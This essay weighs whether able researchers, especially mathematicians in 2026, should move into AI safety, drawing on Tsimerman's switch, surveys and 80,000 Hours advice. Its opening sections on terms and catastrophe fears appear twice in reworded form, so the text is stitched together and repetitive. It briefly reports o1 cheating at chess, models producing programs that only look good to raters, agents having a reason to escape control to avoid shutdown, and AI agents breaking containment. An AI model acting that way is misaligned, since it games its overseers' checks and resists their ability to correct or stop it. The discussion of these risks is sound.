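# Should highly able people work on AI safety now, before AI outperforms human researchers?

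## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. It includes technical research, policy and the organisations that support them. In 2026, as AI systems began to settle famous open problems in mathematics, a number of accomplished researchers considered leaving their subjects for AI safety while people could still make a difference. In *Mathematicians are feeling the doom*, an academic mathematician recalled that a year earlier colleagues had responded to talk of human extinction with incredulous stares, but now they stared and then asked, "So what should I do now?"

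The best-known person to have faced the decision is Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto. In July 2026 he won a Fields Medal, the highest award in mathematics, and immediately announced a move to AI safety. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gives two reasons for the move: Tsimerman saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed, and he feared that AI could kill everyone. These reasons should be considered separately, because a person whose subject AI is about to take over loses little by leaving it but may not be useful elsewhere. Tsimerman first planned to join OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. By September he had co-founded the independent Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), whose first full research semester begins in January 2027, according to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help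 establish safe superintelligence*.

A less famous mathematician, physicist or engineer in late 2026 has roughly the same options, which are to stay, train further, or move.

There is a serious case for staying in one's own field. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, objects that "what will happen to mathematics?" is a spectator's question, and wants mathematicians to decide the answer themselves. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written by 32 mathematicians, calls for the profession to change how it hires and rewards people, and to build partnerships with industry and government on issues including AI safety. So a person can stay and still contribute to AI safety. Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, goes further and expects the control of AI to create a great many skilled jobs in every line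 of work, for people who know that work.

Training can take weeks or years. In late 2025 the University of Sydney ran a six-week research programme for mathematicians, the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'*. In *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do*, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with a large social effect, recommends that most people at the start of a career spend one to three years building a relevant skill if they can't find a job or fellowship right away. It usually recommends that people with some work experience move into the field by spending 20 to 200 hours on reading and conversations, then applying for jobs.

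### The terms

*Alignment* is the technical problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend. 80,000 Hours mentions that o1, an OpenAI model, cheated to win at chess. That is a small failure of alignment, since anyone who asks for a win at chess means a win by legal moves. Alignment is only one part of AI safety, which also includes measures that wouldn't solve any alignment problem, such as a treaty to slow AI development.

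*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. A system that could replace a tax lawyer and also plan a chemist's experiments would be a candidate, but one that could only prove theorems would not, however hard the theorems. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Chess programs far exceed the best human players, but they aren't superintelligent because they can only play chess.

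A person's *timelines* are their probabilities for when AI will reach a stated level, such as a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 and a 60% chance by the end of 2032. Many predictions that people call timelines are less precise. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), Tsimerman predicts that AI "will be better than mathematicians at doing math within two years". This prediction has a date but no probability, and it concerns mathematics, which AI could master well before it reaches AGI.

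*Automated AI research* means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers with little or no human help. For example, thousands of copies of one model might think up new training methods, run the experiments and choose what to test next. This could arrive before AGI and then lead to AGI quickly. 80,000 Hours estimates that once models come close to human level at this work, the computing power available by 2030 would let them do the work of an AI research workforce 10 to 1,000 times larger.

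*Career capital* means the skills, connections, credentials and savings that make later work more effective. A physicist who spends a year learning to train neural networks builds career capital. So does a junior official who gets to know the people who write AI rules.

### Why many researchers fear a catastrophe

The technical worry, described in an older post called *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, is that current methods for correcting models rely on human supervision, and people will not be able to supervise systems that are much better than they are. Suppose a model writes a program and a person rates it. The ratings push the model towards good programs if the person can tell good ones from bad. But when a program is too long and clever for anyone to check, they push the model towards programs that only look good, and people don't discover the flaws until something breaks.

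Unreliable AI systems could become dangerous as companies train them to act as agents that pursue long-term goals, such as making money. 80,000 Hours argues that such an agent has a reason to escape human control whatever its goal, because it may not reach that goal if people can switch it off. It also describes dangers that don't depend on AI escaping control, including new biological weapons and small groups using AI to lock in their own power.

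Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Gowers remarks that a 30% chance of extinction within five years "in some circles is not an extreme position". Over 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each named someone to its advisory panel. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the report concluded that the risks are growing, especially because safety practices cannot keep up. That is a much weaker claim than Irving's. Neither extinction figure is based on a measured frequency, and I read both as reports of how worried well-informed people are.

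## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. It includes technical research, policy and the organisations that support them. In 2026, as AI systems began to settle famous open problems in mathematics, a number of accomplished researchers considered whether to leave their subjects for AI safety while people could still make a difference to it. An academic mathematician wrote in *Mathematicians are feeling the doom* that a year earlier colleagues had met talk of human extinction with incredulous stares, but now they stared and then asked, "So what should I do now?"

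The best-known person to face this decision is Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto. In July 2026 he won a Fields Medal, the highest award in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was moving to AI safety. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gives two reasons for the move: Tsimerman saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed, and he feared that AI could kill everyone. If AI is about to take over a person's subject, as in the first reason, that person loses little by leaving it but won't necessarily be useful elsewhere. Tsimerman first planned to join OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. By September he had co-founded the independent Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), whose first full research semester begins in January 2027, according to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help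 establish safe superintelligence*.

A less famous mathematician, physicist or engineer in late 2026 has roughly the same options: stay, train further, or move.

There is a serious case for staying in one's field. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, calls "What will happen to mathematics?" a spectator's question and wants mathematicians to decide the answer themselves. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written by 32 mathematicians, calls for the profession to change how it hires and rewards people, and to build partnerships with industry and government that cover AI safety among other things. So a person can stay and still contribute to AI safety. Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, goes further and expects the control of AI to create a huge number of skilled jobs in every line of work.

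Training for AI safety work can take weeks or years. In late 2025 the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute at the University of Sydney ran a six-week research programme for mathematicians, *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'*. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that advises people on careers with a large social effect. Its *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do* advises most people at the start of a career to spend one to three years building a relevant skill if they don't get a job or fellowship right away. It usually recommends that people with some work experience move into the field by spending 20 to 200 hours on reading and conversations, then applying for jobs.

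### The terms

*Alignment* is the technical problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend. 80,000 Hours mentions that o1, an OpenAI model, cheated to win at chess. This was a small failure of alignment, because anyone who asks for a win at chess means a win by legal moves. AI safety includes alignment, but also measures that don't solve any alignment problem, such as a treaty to slow AI development.

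*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. A system that could do a tax lawyer's job and also plan a chemist's experiments might qualify, but one that only proves theorems would not, however hard the theorems. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Chess programs don't qualify because they far exceed the best humans only at chess.

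A person's *timelines* are their probabilities for when AI will reach a stated level, such as AGI. An example is "30% by the end of 2028, 60% by the end of 2032". People often use the term more loosely. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), Tsimerman predicts that AI "will be better than mathematicians at doing math within two years". This prediction has a date but no probability, and it concerns mathematics, which AI could master well before it reaches AGI.

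*Automated AI research* means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers with little or no human help. For example, thousands of copies of one model might think up new training methods, run the experiments and choose what to test next. This could arrive before AGI and then quickly lead to it. 80,000 Hours estimates that once models approach human level at AI research, the computing power available by the end of the decade would make them equivalent to a research workforce 10 to 1,000 times larger.

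*Career capital* means the skills, connections, credentials and savings that make later work more effective. A physicist who spends a year learning to train neural networks builds career capital. So does a junior official who gets to know the people who write AI rules.

### Why many researchers fear a catastrophe

The technical worry, described in an older post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, is that current methods of correcting models rely on human supervision, and people will not be able to supervise superhuman systems reliably. Suppose a model writes programs and a person rates them. The ratings push the model towards good programs if the person can tell which ones are good. But when programs are too long and clever for anyone to check, the ratings push the model towards programs that look good whether or not they are, and nobody discovers the bad ones until something breaks.

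The argument that unreliable systems could be dangerous needs a further step. Companies are training AI systems to act as agents, which pursue long-term goals such as making money. 80,000 Hours argues that such an agent has an incentive to escape human control whatever its goal, because it may never reach that goal if people can switch it off. It also lists dangers that don't require AI to escape human control, such as new biological weapons, or dictators using AI to lock in their power.

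Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI leads to everyone's death at about 50%. Gowers remarks that in some circles a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme view. A broader group of over 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each named someone to its advisory panel. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these experts concluded that the risks are growing, especially because safety practices cannot keep up. This is a much weaker claim than Irving's estimate. The extinction figures reflect how worried some well-informed people are and are not based on measured frequencies.

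Other people think the worry is misplaced, or did until recently. Gowers used to worry more about climate change than about AI. In January 2025 his main argument against extinction risk was that an AI would need wants of its own before it could want to kill anybody. He now considers this one of the first arguments people think of, to which there are already standard replies, and says he is far too uncertain to press any position on others. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago sceptics promised to panic once AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved the great prize problems of mathematics. Both have now happened, so the advice to wait for warning signs no longer holds, but these events don't settle whether the probability of disaster is 5% or 50%.

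### The window argument

The *window* is the period in which a human researcher's work can still change how advanced AI turns out. A short early post, *(AI alignment) Now is special*, makes the point by scale. Humans have existed for over 100,000 years, and only in about 150 of them, by its author's estimate, could anyone make headway on alignment. In about 30 of those the same skills also lead to a pleasant, well-paid career. "Hop to it," the post ends. Written out with its premises, the argument runs:

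1. AI will soon outperform people at research.
2. How advanced AI turns out depends on work done before then.
3. Able people can do that work.
4. So able people should do it now.

The first premise has quickly gained a lot of support. In September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) that AI models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics. By December, Braverman was referring to AI proofs of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The doubts on record are mostly older. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that a fair number of mathematicians at a congress in July expected AI to complement human talent. In August, the mathematician Andreas Thom told The Washington Post (*This may be the first academic profession to see its work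 taken*, 2026) that AI solved problems cleverly, but that the new concepts still came from people working through its proofs. The doubts about AI's ability to solve problems are now out of date. Thom's point about concepts holds up better, and it matters here because AI safety has no counterpart to a proof checker and much of the work is finding out what the problem is. How long people will keep such an advantage is a question for forecasts.

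80,000 Hours qualifies the second premise. It expects unusually good opportunities to continue for one to ten years after AGI arrives, so they may disappear gradually.

People who agree about nearly everything else disagree about the third premise. Tsimerman told Be Giant that "we don't have the right ideas yet" for a safe superintelligence, and takes this as a reason to bring in mathematicians, who are used to not knowing the answer. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* agrees that the ideas are missing, but argues that the problem is so hard that stopping AGI research matters more, and that raising human intelligence would be a better investment. Commenters on *Mathematicians are feeling the doom* add that many of the open problems are either ill-defined or intractable. The central disagreement is about whether skill at solving well-posed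 problems carries over to problems that nobody has yet managed to formulate. Nobody has good evidence on this, and institutes like MAISI will in effect test it.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the person's own effort adds something, starting now is better than starting later, and the work does no harm. The two main replies are objections to these further assumptions. The first-filter reply is that ability is not what is missing, because the first thing that separates people who contribute from people who don't is whether they try to solve the problem at all. The redundancy reply is that most of today's work will not matter, because later AI systems will redo it faster and better.

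### What "high ability" means

In this debate, a highly able person is someone with a record of hard research, or clear promise of it. A test score is not enough, as Quanta Magazine's account of Tsimerman's career shows. At about 16, he got a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship for school pupils. But at Princeton he felt intimidated for two years, and writing a first paper seemed impossible until he had done it. Even after a strong dissertation he had doubts, because many of his problems had come from his adviser, Peter Sarnak, and he wanted to prove that he could set his own agenda. He went on to prove Griffiths' conjecture with two colleagues in 2018 and the full André–Oort conjecture, a deep statement linking arithmetic and geometry, with two others in 2021.

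Contests test whether someone can solve a problem known to have an answer. Research also requires choosing the problem, a skill researchers call *research taste*. Tsimerman nonetheless defends contests because they taught him to keep working on one problem for hours while stuck. A doctoral student who has solved one problem that specialists had failed to solve would count as showing clear promise. So would an engineer who got a system working after several good teams had given up.

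### Three separate questions

People who argue about whether to move into AI safety often treat three questions as one: whether more people should work on the problem, whether a particular person would contribute anything, and whether it is better to start now than later.

A calculation by Gowers shows how much they differ. He writes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, which is 0.001 times a world population of about 8.2 billion. This figure is relevant only to the first question, and it depends on an assumption about what mathematicians can do. If 1,000 mathematicians achieve the reduction between them, the average is 8,200 lives each. A person's *counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens if they do the job and what would have happened otherwise. If an employer could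 have replaced each mathematician with somebody 90% as good, the average counterfactual impact is 820 lives. An even chance that later AI would have done the same work in time halves this to 410.

All these inputs except the population are made up, and someone who fills a post that would otherwise stay empty does not lose the factor of ten. Four hundred expected lives is still an enormous number for one career to save, so people who accept the 0.1% find the case very hard to reject, and the 0.1% deserves most of the scrutiny.

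The usual evidence on whether the problem deserves more people is its *neglectedness*, or how few people and resources it has relative to its importance. 80,000 Hours counts only a few thousand people working full time on the risks of AGI, against millions on conventional social issues. But it is also disputed whether adding people helps or harms, since more people can make things worse if their work mainly speeds up AI. *Mathematicians are feeling the doom* focuses its concern on top mathematicians who join AI companies without having thought about extinction for five minutes. It says talking them out of joining would be enough, and calls recruiting them to alignment "much more of a stretch goal".

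Whether a particular person would add anything depends on their fit for the work and on who else would do it. A topologist may have nothing to contribute even when alignment researchers are scarce, but may contribute a lot to a well-staffed field if they know the right technique.

Someone can agree that AI safety is important and that highly able people should work on it, yet answer either way on whether they should start now. In an older forum exchange, *Is it crunch time yet?*, one respondent advised newcomers to take an ordinary doctorate in AI first, preferring "significantly better help in 5 or 10 years" to weak help straight away. That respondent clearly thought the problem important and wanted the newcomers' help. The advice holds only if AI does not outperform human researchers within those five or ten years.

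## How careers changed as forecasts shortened

Calls for able people to work on AI safety predate the belief that AGI is near. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, a post from spring 2025, says the careers adviser has ranked AI risk as its top problem since 2016. As late as 2020, most of its staff expected AGI much later than they did by 2025. So the original case for the work didn't depend on AGI arriving within a few years, and people who doubt today's short forecasts can still accept it. Shorter forecasts mainly changed the advice about how soon to start and how much else to give up.

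### Before 2025

Attempts to recruit mathematicians go back even further. One person on the forum LessWrong recalls that around 2012 to 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first alignment groups, often described alignment as more of a mathematics problem than a programming problem, and that there was some effort to break it into small puzzles mathematicians would enjoy. The same person adds that MIRI later mostly gave up on finishing its technical programme in time. In 2022 LessWrong users discussed whether anyone had tried to persuade Terence Tao, perhaps the most famous living mathematician, to work on alignment.

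These efforts seem to have attracted few academics. In the summer of 2026, the mathematician who described colleagues' incredulous stares knew of only one other academic mathematician, Tsimerman, who wrote about AI killing everyone.

In the earlier years, newcomers were often advised to train first. The researcher who recommended an ordinary doctorate in AI guessed that fewer than half of AI safety researchers would say it was already "crunch time". Another respondent, judging by how organisations behaved, concluded that even people who thought a lot about AI risk had not agreed that time was running out. Other fields, such as biosecurity, also needed people who were good with numbers and computers. This respondent would never have turned away anyone who wanted to work on alignment, but thought newcomers should treat "it's crunch time" as a hypothesis rather than a starting assumption.

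### 80,000 Hours narrows its focus

80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to put its proactive effort into helping people prepare for AGI. It thought that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, that people could still influence it because governments and companies had not yet settled the laws and norms, and that 80,000 Hours was well placed to help more people do so.

The decision meant that 80,000 Hours would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI and would set a higher standard for listing such jobs. It accepted that other problems would become more neglected, and called the change a bet that might fail. It suggested that someone else start a careers service for fields such as biosecurity and nuclear security. It also said that not everyone who wants to do as much good as possible should work on AI.

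The post suggests that individuals check whether their behaviour matches their own AGI timelines, and consider plans that produce results sooner. Suppose someone plans to spend six years on a doctorate and four more building a reputation before advising a government. If they think there is a 60% chance of AGI within ten years, the plan is inconsistent with their own forecast, because AGI is more likely than not to arrive before they start advising.

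At least one forecast also got longer. Until January 2026 the post referred to "AGI by 2030". 80,000 Hours then changed this to "within the next decade", because it had come to think AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though it gave each period a probability below 50%. It kept the same strategy, perhaps because the advice is sound for a range of dates. That is plausible, since a person who starts in 2026 has little time to spare under either forecast. But 80,000 Hours had also said it would set a fairly high threshold for changing course, so the unchanged strategy is only weak evidence that the advice doesn't depend on the forecast.

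### What AI proved in 2026

Mathematics is the most complete example of a profession reacting to AI, partly because mathematicians can date the change almost to the month. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) describes a test from February in which eleven mathematicians published ten problems from their own research. They had solved each problem in about five pages but had not yet published the solutions. Two commercial AI systems did poorly. The best entry, Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia, solved six. The results convinced Jeremy Avigad, who directs a US institute that supports computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, that AI would soon prove theorems better than people can.

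Four results over the next nine months turned that forecast into something most mathematicians had to take seriously:

- In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. The model found arrangements with more pairs than that. Understanding AI quotes the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon calling this "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry.
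- In July Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map built from polynomials has an inverse of the same kind. The counterexample fitted in a tweet. Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, remarks that a few months earlier a result like this could have won a young mathematician a tenure-track job.
- On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a million dollars each. An argument about credit started immediately.
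- In November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and with it the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks. Only a month earlier, Tao had publicly guessed that people and AI would prove the hypothesis together in around 2050.

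The first two results are counterexamples, which can settle a question without offering much of a theory. In July, people could therefore still believe that AI was good at searching and that humans would keep the deeper work. The later proofs make this harder to believe. They also created a new kind of work, which is rewriting proofs so that people can follow them. The Riemann proof consists of about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, which accepts it, but mathematicians have only begun to write a readable version.

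Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes Scott Aaronson, who no longer expects that anyone will ever need him to prove a theorem. If he is right, mathematics now loses far less when a talented problem-solver moves to AI safety than it would have in 2024.

### Tsimerman's announcement

On 23 July, at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, the year's four new Fields medallists told the press what they would do next (Cohen, 2026, *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI*). One would keep working on partial differential equations, one wanted to experiment with AI, and one had no idea. The fourth, Tsimerman, was going to OpenAI to work on safety.

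The next day Tsimerman told Understanding AI that he wanted to use the publicity to direct as many people as possible into AI safety. *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (Rieger, 2026) gives two further reasons: he considers AI safety the most important question of our time, and he thought the best place to work on it was inside a company that builds the models.

Tsimerman feared AI before the summer's results. In 2025 he had co-written a paper classifying the ways AI might kill most or all of humanity. He had also stopped taking graduate students who weren't engaging with AI, because he couldn't be sure that mathematics had a future, and had moved his own research away from number theory. Winning the medal gave him an audience for these views. His case is therefore a poor guide to how an ordinary mathematician responds to an AI breakthrough, but a fairly good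 example of someone acting on their own timelines, as 80,000 Hours recommends.

It was less clear what he would contribute. Cohen reports that Tsimerman wanted to apply the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to AI, including to measure its progress and understand its decisions. The machine learning professor Luca Ambrogioni joked that this was like hiring Lionel Messi as a project manager. The joke raises a serious objection, since a medal for number theory does not show that its winner would be good at AI safety research.

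Reports also differ on how much he gave up. Rieger says he was leaving the University of Toronto, while Cohen says he was taking leave from it. The difference matters to anyone thinking of following him, because a tenured professor on leave can try AI safety for a year and then return to the same job, which a postdoctoral researcher on a two-year contract may not be able to do. His plans changed quickly, and within two months he had co-founded MAISI.

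Most of his colleagues were worried about their jobs instead. The mathematician who wrote about the stares says that job loss is the main reason mathematicians feel doom. That worry gives them a reason to leave mathematics, but no more reason to go into AI safety than to join a finance firm or an AI company. The same writer had no good answer for colleagues who asked what to do. One mathematician who replied to the post had just put online a collection of open problems in AI safety for mathematicians, organised into eight research agendas. Claude and GPT had generated more than 100 pages of it.

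### The meeting at OpenAI

In early August about 40 mathematicians met at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco to discuss what people would do once AI was far better than them at research. Tsimerman was one of the organisers. The meeting had been planned for months, but it took place just after OpenAI released a list of ten new results in mathematics and computer science.

Daniel Litt, a colleague of Tsimerman's at Toronto, gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics". In his worst case, AI produces so much advanced research that nobody has much reason to keep human experts, and their expertise disappears. Litt told The Washington Post that he considers this unlikely, but that mathematicians need to act to prevent it. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI who helped organise the day, described milder futures. Mathematics might become more like software engineering, with hundreds of people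 and AI systems working on a single problem, or more like running a museum, where people select from what AI discovers. Another possibility was that the whole field would move into AI safety.

The participants didn't agree on what they wanted, and Tsimerman said the point was to have the conversation. OpenAI's role as host matters because its models prompted the meeting and it also hires mathematicians. But Litt's talk suggests that OpenAI did not exclude the bleak view from the programme.

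### The declaration, and why Gowers did not sign

By September the mood was angrier. Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published their declaration. They argue that a famous problem is a landmark, and that after somebody solves it, the community spends years discussing and simplifying the proof until, ideally, a student can learn it from a textbook. Mathematicians also give students problems to develop their skills. Companies that use the same problems as benchmarks want only the answer, which they often announce in a rush. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false verdicts quickly could destroy the process that gave the problems their value.

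The "misalignment" in the declaration's title is between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematicians. AI safety researchers use the term differently, although the medallists connect their concern to wider problems that all of humanity might face. They don't mention extinction or urge anybody to change field, so a mathematician could agree with the whole declaration and still have no view on whether to work on AI safety.

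The declaration gained over 7,200 signatures within five days, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Some of the signatories had recently been much more positive about AI. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their*, points out that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal alongside Tsimerman, had predicted in July that AI would help mathematicians and not replace them, and he signed seven weeks later. The two positions are compatible, since someone can expect AI to be useful and still object to how companies use it.

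Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics was in crisis but did not sign the medallists' letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) says that perhaps his main reason was the claim that solving problems is only a means to understanding. He thinks mathematicians range from those who seek understanding to help them solve problems to those who solve problems to help them understand, and he is glad that the subject has had both. He places himself with the problem-solvers, as does Tsimerman, who also did not sign. Gowers did not want to tell a large fraction of his colleagues that their temperament was wrong, and he worried about a bitter split in the profession.

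Gowers's group in Cambridge tries to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people find proofs. Language models have now succeeded without any of the group's insights. This has removed one of the main motivations for the work, though Gowers still considers it valuable.

His distinction helps explain why people with the same information chose differently. People who do mathematics for the pleasure of being first to solve a hard problem have lost most of what drew them to it, while those who do it to understand things have a great deal of new material to understand. The first group is therefore easier to recruit to other work, including AI safety. It is uncertain whether they are also better recruits, because much of the difficulty in AI safety is working out what the problems are.

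Two other critics attacked the declaration on opposite grounds. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, told Proofs and Prompts that the objections would look worse with time, and compared problem-solving to finding longitude, an old skill that nobody misses now that we have GPS. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed with the medallists about understanding but thought their complaint naive, because companies have commercial goals and so naturally have different aims. He added that universities had spent decades rewarding mathematicians for output and could hardly blame machines for being good at it. He thought the medallists had wasted a chance to propose a better way to reward people.

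### Staying, refusing, or joining a company

Senior mathematicians have most often advised staying in the field and changing what the job involves. In March, Avigad urged mathematicians to "own" AI by taking an active part in how people use it. In October, *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposed that the profession stop treating priority and publication lists as decisive. It recommended judging job candidates by their talks, discussion and mentoring as well as their papers, and setting up research labs where groups think together and check what AI produces. DeepTech reports that in China, the Fields medallist Shing-Tung Yau called the Riemann proof a good omen and is founding a journal for AI-assisted mathematics.

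In *Letter to a worried student*, David Madore (2026), a professor in Paris, gives more personal advice to a student wondering whether to change career. He says he is extremely concerned and promises nothing, but he thinks computers can't understand things for us. That is a reason for mathematics to continue, but it doesn't guarantee that the student could make a living from it.

Some senior mathematicians suggest that their younger colleagues could specialise in "proof digestion", which means turning unreadable machine proofs into surveys, concepts and textbooks. In a survey of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, more than half said they would rather leave than do only that. One respondent, according to DeepTech, suspected that the idea appeals mainly to tenured professors and technology companies, and that no funder would support a whole generation to do it. AI may also learn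 to do this work. Universities' need for teachers gives the profession some protection, and DeepTech expects it to give this generation a few more years.

Others want mathematics to keep AI out. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* discusses the mathematician Weinreich's call for "total opposition to artificial mathematics". Departments would restrict students' use of AI, reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid it, and give AI-free papers more weight in tenure decisions. The post rejects this, arguing that anyone who cares about the applications of mathematics can't ignore what AI discovers. In September, a group of prominent mathematicians also launched an Association for Human Mathematics, which they had begun preparing before the Navier–Stokes result. Rules inside mathematics departments would do little for AI safety, because companies would keep training the same models. Organised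 pressure on the companies might do more, and the Association's founders share the medallists' view that mathematics is a test case for everybody else.

Some mathematicians have gone to work on making AI more capable. Ken Ono left academia for Axiom Math, a start-up that builds AI for mathematics. Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Ono told about 150 students and staff at Berkeley that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer exists, and that they needed to brace themselves. Quanta Magazine describes an angry audience that interrupted every slide. One person was understandably unsure what the takeaway was, since a warning to brace gives no guidance on whether to retrain, leave or wait.

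AI companies have made it a little easier to stay. In October the Simons Foundation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced a $15 million programme for workshops, checking AI-assisted results and developing professional standards. A commenter on Tao's blog worked out that this would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdoctoral posts.

### How many people moved

The best figures on career intentions come from the survey just mentioned, which three MIT graduate students published on 29 October. It covers 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at about 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. The main question, quoted in Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026), was whether the probability of continuing in academic mathematics had gone up or down "over the last couple of months". Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026)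 gives more exact percentages.

| Subject of the question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of staying in academic mathematics | 69.9% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a tenure-track post | 76.3% harder | 6.9% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI in research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

These are large majorities, but the first row measures only the direction of change. A student whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as one whose chance fell from 90% to 10%. Students' decisions are a better measure of how many will leave. While 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, only 8% had decided to, and a further 56% were undecided. The 8% is about 21 people if it refers to all 268 respondents, or about 17 if it refers only to those who had considered a change.

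The sample probably also overstates the gloom. The students first meant to survey their own department, so that they could write to it about the problems AI was causing, and the questionnaire then spread to other universities. Answering was voluntary, and people with complaints were probably keener to respond. The students themselves warn that the survey doesn't represent mathematicians in general. However, they collected the answers before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* (Chu, 2026) shows how fast opinion was moving. At an MIT panel in mid-November, the Northwestern mathematician Bryna Kra said that the past two months had changed mathematics more than the past hundred years.

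Funding cuts, as well as AI, make young scientists think of leaving. In *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed 916 young biomedical researchers in the US shortly after the government began to cut and freeze research grants in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than six months earlier, and the drop was caused by the loss of funding. American mathematicians have faced cuts too. Avigad mentions that when the National Science Foundation launched his institute, it was reducing the budgets of all its other mathematics institutes. The MIT survey included some questions specifically about AI, but its main question did not separate the effect of AI from that of everything else that happened in those months.

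Intentions to leave academia are also weak evidence of where people will go, since someone who gives up on a tenure-track post might join an AI company, a bank or a school. The evidence here of actual moves into AI safety is anecdotal. Tsimerman moved, and so did a postdoctoral researcher in mathematical physics who mentioned it in the LessWrong discussion. According to the original post, senior mathematicians are leaving for the leading AI companies and many more will follow, but it gives no count. It also reports that private conversations have led about 20 people to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 5%, though they may not change jobs as a result.

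We can't tell from such stories how often mathematicians move into AI safety. We would need to know how many apply to AI safety programmes each year, how many resign from universities, and what they leave to do. This matters to someone deciding now, because one more mathematician adds less if hundreds are already moving into the field than if Tsimerman is almost the only one.

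## Estimating how long human research will matter

Human research on AI safety can stop mattering because AI becomes better at research than people are, or because companies and governments have already made the important decisions. These can happen years apart, in either order.

Suppose an AI company automates its research in 2028, and governments respond by banning further training until somebody can show that it is safe. Human alignment researchers might have little to add after that, but a person who knows how to inspect data centres could still change the outcome in 2033. Or suppose that in 2028 a company deploys a system that gives it lasting control over much of the economy, while people are still better than AI at finding flaws in alignment methods. Those people could keep publishing good papers, but it would be too late for anyone to act on them. 80,000 Hours expects the most pivotal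 moments to come with the first deployment of systems "powerful enough to lock in certain futures".

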